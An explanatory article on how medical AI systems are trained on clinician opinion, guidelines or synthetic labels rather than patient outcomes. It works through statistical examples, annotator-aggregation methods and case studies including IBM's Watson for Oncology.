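# Whether clinician-written or synthetic labels make medical AI follow expert opinion instead of patient outcomes

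## What are medical AI systems trained on when patient outcomes are missing?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from examples to do part of a clinician's work, such as grading a scan, estimating the risk of an operation or recommending a drug. Developers usually train it by supervised learning. They give a program many cases, each with the answer they want, called the *label*, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. They also need labels to test the program, which they do by counting how often its answers match the labels on cases held back from training.

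Systems that recommend treatment are mostly trained on labels that record things like what a doctor would have done, what a guideline advises, or which of two answers a clinician preferred, rather than whether patients got better. A model trained this way can become very good at agreeing with experts, but the labels alone aren't enough to determine whether it also helps patients.

### One patient, three possible labels

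Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI neglects what happens to patients after treatment. One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium. She took her five medicines inconsistently, and a recent scan showed that her heart was pumping less well than before. Her doctor worked out that one of the medicines, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. Furosemide, which she took to drain the swelling, was lowering her potassium. The doctor replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified the rest. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions from guidelines and similar documents, produced a "guideline-directed" plan for the same case that raised the furosemide dose and added more drugs. According to the published case report, the doctor's plan worked for both her heart and the swelling.

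A developer training a model on this woman's record could label it with the doctor's plan, the guideline-based plan, or the result. Only the result is an *outcome*, something that happened to a real patient after treatment. The two plans are *proxy labels*, which stand in for the quantity the developer cares about. The person or AI model that supplies a label is the *annotator*. If the developer later scores other systems against the doctor's plan, that plan becomes the *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct in the test even if the plan was poor.

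Here the outcome happened to support the doctor's choice, but a label copied from the doctor's plan would be the same even if the plan had failed. The outcome is also incomplete evidence, because it shows only how one plan went. No record contains the *counterfactual outcome*, which is how this woman would have fared on more furosemide.

### Recorded outcomes and expert grades

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known, large-scale systems that show the difference. The first is a surgical risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, built on the college's quality-improvement programme (ACS NSQIP). The second is a Google model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

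Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, used data on 1,414,006 patients who had operations at 393 hospitals. Trained and audited reviewers at each hospital established what had happened to every patient within 30 days of surgery, from the medical record or by contacting the patient after discharge. Of these patients, 18,909 (1.3%) died and 126,921 (9.0%) had at least one of a list of complications. The calculator uses 21 facts known before surgery to estimate the risk of eight such outcomes. Its predictions of death were scored against the recorded deaths rather than surgeons' opinions, and the c-statistic was 0.944, which means that in about 94% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died.

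Opinion enters elsewhere in the same tool, because surgeons may raise an estimate when they know something that the 21 facts leave out. Bilimoria and colleagues tested this feature by giving 80 surgeons ten written scenarios. Agreement among the surgeons on the adjustments ranged from 80% to 100%, but the scenarios had no data on deaths or complications to check the adjustments against.

The retinal model was both trained and tested on clinicians' grades. For training, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, had 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees grade 128,175 images, each image three to seven times. For testing, the reference standard was the majority decision of seven or eight specialists. The model matched the majority very closely, and better than the specialists matched each other. In the larger test set, the specialists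 were unanimous on only 19.6% of the images that the majority judged serious enough to refer. Gulshan and colleagues contrast such grades with "hard" outcomes like mortality, and warn that their model may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a later validation on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, found the algorithm far more sensitive than the local graders (0.97 against 0.74). The reference standard was again the judgment of a panel of specialists, so the result shows that a model can outperform one group of annotators when another group supplies the correct answers.

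These grades are more than opinion, because a damaged blood vessel is either in the photograph or not, and more careful graders can get closer to the truth. But screening is meant to save people's sight, and none of these labels records whether anyone kept it. Gulshan and colleagues left open whether using the model would improve care and outcomes. According to Cabitza (2026), the standard method assumes that correct, objective labels exist to train on, and this may be the most fundamental fault in medical machine learning.

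### The substitutes, from graded scans to AI judges

Grades of real cases, like the retinal ones, are the labels most closely tied to patients. Ophthalmologists assign the grades, but each eye belongs to a real patient, so a developer could in principle trace that patient some years later and add their later vision outcomes to the data.

In an expert-written case, clinicians write both the patient's details and the recommended treatment, as they did for Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser. The patient is invented, so there is no follow-up to supply an outcome. Outcomes could influence the case only if the clinicians modelled it on someone whose later course they knew, or took the treatment from a trial's results.

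Developers can also have software generate the cases, the labels or both from an authoritative text. Kaul and Khurshid describe two sets of exam-style questions, RxQA and TreatmentPC. Their makers generated the patients and checked the answers automatically, mainly against official drug leaflets, and pharmacists then reviewed RxQA. The judgement in these labels comes from the regulator and manufacturer behind the leaflet, and from the language model that turned it into questions. Such labels contain some information about outcomes, since leaflets and guidelines draw on trials that recorded them, but that information has been averaged and filtered. Leaflets exist to limit what a manufacturer may claim in its marketing, and they don't cover off-label use (use for purposes the regulator has not approved), which makes up 30–80% of all prescribing in some fields.

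Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a liver-cancer model on both real outcomes and guideline labels. They took about 30,000 real cases from SEER, a United States cancer registry that lists facts such as tumour size and months of survival, and used language models to expand each entry into a hospital-style narrative that included guideline reasoning. Three senior clinicians rated 140 of these synthetic records for fidelity and gave them 4.81 out of 5 on average, which shows that the records look plausible to clinicians. Training rewarded the model separately for survival estimates that matched recorded survival and for treatment rankings that matched a guideline-consistent list.

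Preference labels need no correct answer at all. An annotator, often a clinician, looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers train the model towards the preferred kind. Usually the annotator sees only text. An outcome could still get in if the comparison were between two patients' courses of treatment and the better course were the one that went better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points in this direction: its source of preferences is discharge summaries, which describe how patients responded and how they ended up. (Even then, a doctor wrote the summary and a language model interprets it.)

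The most indirect substitute for patient outcomes is a rubric score from an AI judge. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers against it. In HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, clinicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 applies them. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the dataset contains no ground truth beyond clinicians' opinions. Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training, and what the judge overlooks then affects what the model learns. The scores could reflect patient outcomes if the rubric's writers based the criteria on trial results or follow-up data instead of their own sense of what a good answer looks like.

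### Why developers settle for them

One reason outcomes are missing is that they can take years to appear, as with survival after liver cancer or loss of sight from diabetes. An ophthalmologist can grade a photograph right away. The surgical calculator could use outcomes because its designers limited follow-up to 30 days, and even that required trained staff at every hospital.

Outcomes are also scattered across hospitals, since a patient may have an operation in one and a complication in another. United States law requires health records to use standard formats, but Kaul and Khurshid note that these formats let systems exchange data without ensuring that the data means the same thing in each system. They also acknowledge that most such databases are not ready for large-scale training. Publications and guidelines are much easier to get. They make up most of the readily available medical training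 data, and the tools for processing them are mature.

Privacy probably explains less about why patient outcomes are missing from training data than it seems to. Developers already train medical models on large amounts of sensitive patient data, and Kaul and Khurshid don't consider a treatment's result inherently more sensitive than the notes and scans now in use. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* (Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2018) had already listed scarce labels and legal limits on health records among the field's obstacles.

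The hardest obstacle is that outcomes exist only for the treatment a patient received. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest to predict who would recover if life support continued. Nobody can know this for 1,429 of them, because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment or another fatal complication had intervened. Earlier researchers often counted such deaths as failures to recover, but a model trained on that label largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for cases like this, where past decisions determine which patients have a known outcome.

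Shen and colleagues used expert guesses for patients whose outcomes were uncertain. Three to five clinicians reviewed each of these patients and chose one of seven probability bands for the patient's recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers then trained models on both the known outcomes and the guesses. Making the model agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known, so a developer has to choose how much weight to give each kind of label. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because they were guessing about other patients, who may have been quite different. Shen and colleagues treat the guesses as a record of what experts believe.

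Some tasks have no patient outcome to measure. People have to judge whether a letter to a patient is clear or its tone kind, and Kaul and Khurshid accept people as the final arbiters of qualities such as empathy. Open-ended text also has no single correct version to compare it with. Clinicians can grade the text, but not as fast as software now writes it, so AI judges are used. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

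### What general medical models actually train on

Kaul and Khurshid tabulated the training data of 20 models built since 2023 for general medical use, excluding models for highly specific tasks. Sixteen are language models, and the other four were trained only on health records, as sequences of coded events. The counts below include data used only implicitly, for instance as part of a large web crawl.

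| Kind of training data | Language models (16) | Health-record models (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 16 | 0 |
| Medical publications | 16 | 0 |
| Question-and-answer training sets | 15 | 0 |
| Clinical trials | 14 | 0 |
| Clinical guidelines | 14 | 0 |
| Real patient data | 9 | 4 |
| Treatments paired with real outcomes | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. *Real patient data* covers scans, notes and diagnoses from actual people, and more than half of the language models were trained on some. None were trained on records of both the treatment a patient received and what followed. A chest X-ray with a radiologist's report is real patient data, but its label is still the radiologist's reading. Codes in a hospital record can mislead in a similar way. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) notes that a pneumonia code may mean only that someone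 checked the patient for pneumonia. One of Google's Med-Gemini models was nearly an exception, since it was trained on outcome data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, but not on the treatment data.

The largest health-record model has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the language models whose sizes Kaul and Khurshid could list have 3.8 billion to 540 billion. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained Comet, a group of health-record models from the records company Epic, on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, in the order the events occurred. Comet learns to predict the next event, such as a prescription, laboratory result or diagnosis. Because prescriptions and later events are in the same sequence, it can estimate, for example, the three-year risk of heart disease for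 someone starting a new diabetes drug. The estimate reflects what usually happens after people start the drug, whether or not the drug causes it.

Specialised language models, which are not in the table, have also begun to use outcomes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model learns to propose treatments by imitating doctors' treatment decisions in past records, and a separate component trained on those patients' outcomes selects among the proposals.

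## Why does a model trained on expert opinion reproduce that opinion?

When the labels are the treatments experts chose, a model fits them best by predicting how often experts choose each treatment for a given kind of patient. Its training doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so it can't learn that a popular treatment works badly.

### What the model learns

Suppose a thousand patients look identical to the model because their records contain the same facts. Experts chose treatment A for 80% of them and treatment B for the rest. Write the label as 1 for A and 0 for B. The model has to give one prediction, p, for all of these patients. If the developer measures error as the squared difference between prediction and label, the average error is

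0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p² = (p − 0.8)² + 0.16

which is smallest when p = 0.8. The remaining 0.16 comes from disagreement among the experts, and no model can remove it using the same facts. Log loss, the measure of error that most classifiers and language models use, has its minimum at the same p. In general, a flexible enough model with enough data learns the expected label given the case, which is the average label among all cases that look the same to it.

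For a treatment a and a case x, the model therefore learns

q(a, x) = P(an expert chooses a | x)

A developer who wants to help patients needs a different quantity:

m(a, x) = E(outcome if the patient receives a | x)

If the outcome is survival, m is the share of patients like x who would survive if all of them received treatment a. Estimating m from patient records is hard because the records contain each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received.

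A model trained on expert choices usually recommends the treatment with the highest q. That is also the best treatment only if the experts' most common choice for x has the highest m. The two quantities don't need to be close to each other. A 55–45 split among experts is enough to produce the right recommendation if the 55% are right, and a unanimous panel produces the wrong one if everybody on it is wrong. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of q more precise. (The argument carries over to preference labels.)

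### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hypothetical disease has two groups of patients, P and Q, that both doctors and the model can tell apart. Group P makes up 70% of patients and does better on treatment A, with 80% surviving compared with 70% on treatment B. Group Q makes up the other 30% and does better on B, with 65% surviving compared with 50% on A. All experts correctly choose A for P, but 80% of them also choose A for Q.

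The imitating model recommends A for everyone because A is the most common label in both groups. Its expected agreement with the labels is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94%. If every patient receives the recommended treatment, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% survive. The table compares this rule with the other possible rules and with the experts.

| Rule | Expected agreement with expert labels | Survival |
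|---|---|---|
| A for everyone (the imitating model) | 94% | 71% |
| Whatever a randomly chosen expert would do | 90.4% | 71.9% |
| A for P, B for Q | 76% | 75.5% |
| B for P, A for Q | 24% | 64% |
| B for everyone | 6% | 68.5% |

The best rule saves 45 more patients in every thousand than the imitating model, but a developer who chose between the two by agreement with the experts would pick the imitating model. Agreement still helps rule out the two rules at the bottom of the table, which are bad because the experts are right about the larger group.

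The imitating model also agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other (94% against 90.4%), but it saves slightly fewer patients than they do. It never recommends B for group Q, so it misses the 20% of expert choices for that group that were correct. Google's retinal model also matched the specialists' majority better than the specialists matched each other. We would expect this from any model that learns the most common answer well, whether or not that answer is right.

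### Random error and shared error

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several experts and combine their answers. This reduces random errors, which differ from person to person, such as when one annotator is tired or another misreads a number. It doesn't correct errors that annotators share because they learned from the same textbooks or lack the same information.

Suppose annotators estimating a patient's chance of survival are too optimistic by 10 percentage points on average, and their individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected squared error of the average of n independent annotators is b² + s²/n, where b is the shared error and s is the standard deviation. One annotator is typically off by about 22 points and the average of 25 by about 11, but adding more annotators can't reduce the typical error below the 10 points they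 share.

This is why Kaul and Khurshid can accept that a majority consensus usually has a lower average error than the average clinician and still hold that agreement has no strict relationship with the truth.

With votes, combining annotators can make the labels worse. If five independent annotators each choose A for a group Q patient with probability 0.8, the majority chooses A 94% of the time. (It's a coincidence that this matches the 94% agreement above.) Since B is the better treatment, voting raises the share of wrong labels from 80% to 94%. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems, states that when there are two possible answers, majority voting has an error rate that no number of extra voters can remove exactly when something the voters have in common can push the whole group's accuracy below chance. Group Q meets this condition because only 20% of the experts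 choose the better treatment.

Annotators can also share some of their errors. If r is the average correlation between their errors, then n annotators give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand annotators give about as much information as ten independent ones.

The correlation can be much higher when the annotators are AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so the reference standard here was also opinion. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the main test's 1,000 items, compared with roughly 94% expected if they had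 erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators shared fewer errors and were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by the same measure, depending on the dataset.

More accurate annotators can make more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the most accurate AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 in the main group of ten. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

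A much older example from farming suggests that human experts can share an error too. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of models built from experts' forecasts, reports that a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a statistical model of a typical expert matched their predictions closely. But the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to ear length. Hughes didn't report how accurate the experts' own predictions were, so the evidence against them is indirect.

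### Estimating the true label with Dawid-Skene

A simple vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method that estimates each annotator's reliability without knowing the true labels. Its data came from anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model and reanalyses the same data.

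The method assumes that every case has one true category, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a table of error rates, giving the probability of each possible rating for each true category. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the true category of every case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each rating to cases in it.
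3. For each case and each category, multiply how common the category is by the probability that each annotator would give the rating they gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the new probabilities for the true category.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method gives less weight to an annotator who often contradicts the others for no clear reason, and it can correct for one who regularly rates patients one point too high. In the reanalysis by Pullin and colleagues, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to a single category as the true one for 40 of the 45 patients.

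The multiplication in the third step is valid only if annotators err independently once the true category is fixed. Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that it makes the method a naive Bayes model, a simple classifier that treats each piece of evidence as separate. Shared errors violate the assumption, and some of them can't be detected from the ratings alone.

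Suppose five annotators label only the patients in group Q, and each chooses A 80% of the time. Either A is correct and each annotator errs 20% of the time, or B is correct and each errs 80% of the time. Any given set of votes has the same probability under both explanations, so the votes can't show which is true. For example, all five annotators choose A for 33% of patients either way. The method chooses between the explanations by assuming that annotators are mostly right, which Pullin and colleagues build into their software as a default accuracy of about 60%. It therefore concludes that A is correct and the annotators are 80% accurate, when in fact B is correct and they are 20% accurate.

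If a developer applies the method to both groups together, the method may identify group Q as the patients who receive dissenting votes. It still can't determine whether the dissenters are right, because the votes would be the same if A were the better treatment for Q.

Pullin and colleagues' second dataset shows where this could matter in a clinic. Five dentists judged from X-rays alone whether teeth had cavities, and all five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy. The method estimated that four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but weaker on cavities, and that the fifth was very good at recognising cavities but weaker on healthy teeth. But if some cavities don't show up on an X-ray, all five dentists will miss them, and the method will count those teeth as healthy.

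Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. Tests that measure the same biomarker tend to fail on the same patients, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes, and ignoring this biases the estimates of accuracy. Positively correlated errors make tests look more accurate than they are, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*. That study found no convincing sign of correlated errors among its own genetic tests, so assuming independent errors is sometimes reasonable. Statisticians can add the correlations to the model, but the extra unknowns can leave too little information in the data for a unique answer, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach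 for Latent Class Analysis*.

Some methods combine labels more accurately by modelling how annotators err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tested one such method on three tasks with AI judges, and it outperformed both voting and Dawid-Skene. They also proved that, under some kinds of shared error, methods that assume independence keep making avoidable mistakes no matter how many judges are added. But their approach relies on the pattern of agreement differing between true and false answers. If every annotator has learned the same wrong rule, their agreement looks the same as if the rule were correct. Finding the error then requires information from outside the labels, such as patient outcomes.

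### Eleven clinicians, eleven models

An intensive-care study shows how closely a model can follow the habits of the person who labelled its data. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues trained a separate model on the ratings of each of 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital. The consultants had all rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record consisted of the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate.

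They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.255 across all pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

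One consultant had given the worst rating, E, to 10% of the training records, and the resulting model gave it to 11.2% of the Swiss records. Another consultant had used E for only 1.7% of the training records, and that consultant's model used it for 1.5%. Both models were among the best at reproducing their own consultant's ratings, yet their agreement with each other was only 0.27. The patients and the learning method were the same for both, so the difference came from the labels.

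The models' predictions agreed more for patients who were about to die than for those about to be discharged. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.267 for deaths and 0.174 for discharges. When the researchers used five hours of readings per patient and less extreme cut-offs, it rose to 0.579 for deaths and 0.294 for discharges. This fits the idea that experts differ less when a patient's state is obvious, but the consultants had used the label E so rarely that Sylolypavan and colleagues draw only limited conclusions about the deaths.

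Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants didn't solve the problem, since the model trained on it scored only 0.254 on the Swiss records, where 1 is perfect. Limiting the vote to consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well raised the score to 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore suggest dropping inconsistent annotators before seeking a consensus. That should reduce random error, but the remaining annotators could still make the same mistake repeatedly, as the corn experts seem to have done.

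The low scores are weak evidence against the consultants' judgement. The consultants had rated how ill each patient was at that moment, while the test counted A as a prediction of leaving alive within the hour and E as a prediction of death. Many patients who deserve an E survive the hour. The training set was also small, at sixty records. Nobody had kept the outcomes of the Glasgow patients, so the study can't show which consultant was most accurate.

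Disagreement on this scale also makes it harder to test a model against experts. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three radiologists on chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two. On the split cases, the average gap between radiologists and AI models nearly disappeared. Having a senior colleague settle disagreements doesn't remove the uncertainty, since another might decide differently, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend treating that decision as one more opinion.

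### When the copy beats the expert

A model of an expert can be better than the expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' intuition with statistical formulas, and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Those formulas used the true answers to set the weight of each fact. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviews the more surprising finding that a formula can outperform an expert even when it learns only from that expert's judgements.

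Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality-test scores whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to each psychologist's judgements. For 26 of the 29, the formula predicted the patients' later diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently, because of mood, distraction or the previous case, while the formula applies the same rule to every patient and so removes that random error.

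Dawes then tested the experts' weights by comparing them with random weights, keeping only the direction in which each fact should count. The numbers in the table are correlations between the predictions and the true answers.

| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
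| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The copied formulas beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the copies or better. So the judges' useful knowledge was mostly about which facts matter and in which direction, and the copies gained by applying it consistently. Formulas fitted to the true answers did better still, although with this little data equal weights often matched or beat them. (The "true answer" in the first row was itself a diagnosis, made later with more information.)

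A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, shows the same distinction with survival as the outcome. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded specific features, and rated each biopsy's overall severity. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival times using the doctors' recorded features did predict survival. A model that copied the overall ratings perfectly would have predicted survival no better than the ratings did.

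In the P and Q example, copying experts helps when most of them are right. Suppose 80% of experts now choose B for group Q instead of A, and everything else stays the same. The imitating model then recommends B for all of group Q, and 75.5% of its patients survive, compared with 74.6% for the experts. The model does better because the experts' remaining errors are random and it doesn't repeat them. Here, training on expert labels produces the best possible rule. The model again matches 94% of the labels, as it did when most experts were wrong about Q and its patients did worse than theirs.

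Experts' judgments are more likely to track outcomes well when the experts find out how their decisions turned out. In another experiment that Dawes describes, people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula, and learned the correct value after each attempt. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, far higher than the correlations for the judges in the table, though the task was much simpler than medicine. Kaul and Khurshid argue that clinicians can build up only limited expertise about treatments on their own, because they never see what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

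## What did Watson for Oncology learn from cases written by doctors?

Starting in 2012, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. IBM and the hospital had promised a system based on patient outcomes, but the program IBM sold had learned which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred.

### From announcement to sale

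IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A year later, Memorial Sloan Kettering announced that it would work with IBM on an "outcome and evidence-based" tool for cancer doctors, drawing on the hospital's case histories. Training had started with 1,500 lung cancer cases, according to the hospital's February 2013 announcement, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*. The partners also advertised that Watson could search 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, but didn't explain how the outcomes would affect its advice.

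IBM began selling the program around 2014 and found more customers in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, but only two American hospitals had adopted it. These figures come from Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT.

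### How the doctors trained it

Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, compared the process to an apprenticeship. In CancerNetwork's *IBM Watson Collaboration Aims to Improve Oncology Decision Support Tools*, he explained that a trainee cancer specialist sees 200 to 400 new patients, and that Watson would also learn from cases linked to doctors' decisions. The training went roughly as follows:

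1. The doctors decided which facts about a patient the program needed. For advanced breast cancer, these included how much disease the patient had and whether the tumours were solitary or widespread.
2. Doctors and IBM engineers assembled cases described by those facts. Some were real patients, and others were expert-written cases, which IBM called "synthetic".
3. The doctors sorted the possible treatments for a case into three groups, which users saw as colours: recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red).
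4. Doctors and engineers ran cases through the program together. When it gave an answer the doctors thought was wrong, they looked for the cause and made changes, as Seidman described in The ASCO Post's *Computer-Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time*.

Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* reports that the trainers sometimes decided that the program had been right and they had been wrong. When the patient was invented, there was no outcome to check, so "right" could only mean that the doctors had changed their minds.

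Watson's recommendations came from its training by doctors. It also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display beside the recommendations. The search led some users to think that the advice came from the literature. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, told STAT that the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only after such spread, and the study displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. He couldn't find out from the program why it had recommended the drug.

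### Ranking treatments without trial evidence

STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The oncologists had to decide what to recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients and that he had not seen it improve survival. The group also considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, objected that without evidence they couldn't know whether a treatment belonged in green, Watson's colour for recommended treatments.

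According to Scientific American, the doctors had strong evidence for some of the scenarios, but many others were unclear or depended on what the patient wanted. The program still needed a ranking for those, so the doctors gave one.

Users had reason to expect strong evidence behind a green label. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, from a Chinese lung cancer centre, defines green treatments as those with strong evidence and amber ones as alternatives that rest on clinical judgement. But users couldn't tell from the colour alone whether a treatment was green because of a large trial or because three doctors had agreed on it.

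Outcomes had some influence on the session, because Donahue drew on what he remembered of his own patients. But he couldn't know how they would have done without the surgery.

### The internal criticism of 2017

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) is based on parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which he blamed mostly on Watson's training.

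Norden gave case counts for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. Nobody had used statistics to decide how many were enough. The patients were invented, and one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Some of the hospital's recommendations differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a widely used American reference, and Norden thought some reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".

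These are small numbers for a treatment adviser. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so even 635 cases leave out many combinations. Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists* reports Seidman's estimate that a doctor needed 5 to 7 minutes to enter each case. At that rate, entering all the ovarian cases would take 9 to 12 hours, and the lung cases 53 to 74 hours, not counting any time spent composing them.

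Norden's best-known example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries an official warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed that this advice came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. STAT found no mention of harm to any patient in the documents.

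STAT doesn't report the cause of the error. Few oncologists would knowingly choose bevacizumab for this man, so the program more likely failed to learn from its training cases how much the bleeding mattered than copied a bad preference. IBM could have caught the error without any data on patient outcomes by checking the advice against the drug's warning.

Norden also criticized IBM's evidence that the program worked. Most published studies measured concordance, which ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% according to a later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. Norden warned that IBM had designed these studies in a way that made negative findings unlikely, and that a rigorous study could embarrass the company and damage its business because the product was already on sale.

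### Three separate faults

Watson for Oncology's invented patients, small number of annotators and lack of outcome data are separate problems, though accounts of the system often treat them as one. A developer could fix any of them without fixing the others.

| Fault | Possible repair | What the repair leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The patients were invented | Use the records of real patients | The labels are still the treatments that doctors preferred |
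| One or two doctors labelled each cancer | Ask more doctors, or use national guidelines | Doctors can share the same mistaken belief |
| Outcomes played no part in the training | Train on what happened after each treatment | The records don't show how patients would have done on another treatment |

The hospital told STAT that early training in 2014 included historical cases from real patients, before IBM decided that invented ones were more suitable. In 2017 Seidman described the training cases as a mixture of real and made-up ones, and the bladder cancer team planned to add real cases in later sessions. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Norden's description of the cases as synthetic, so the proportion of real patients is uncertain.

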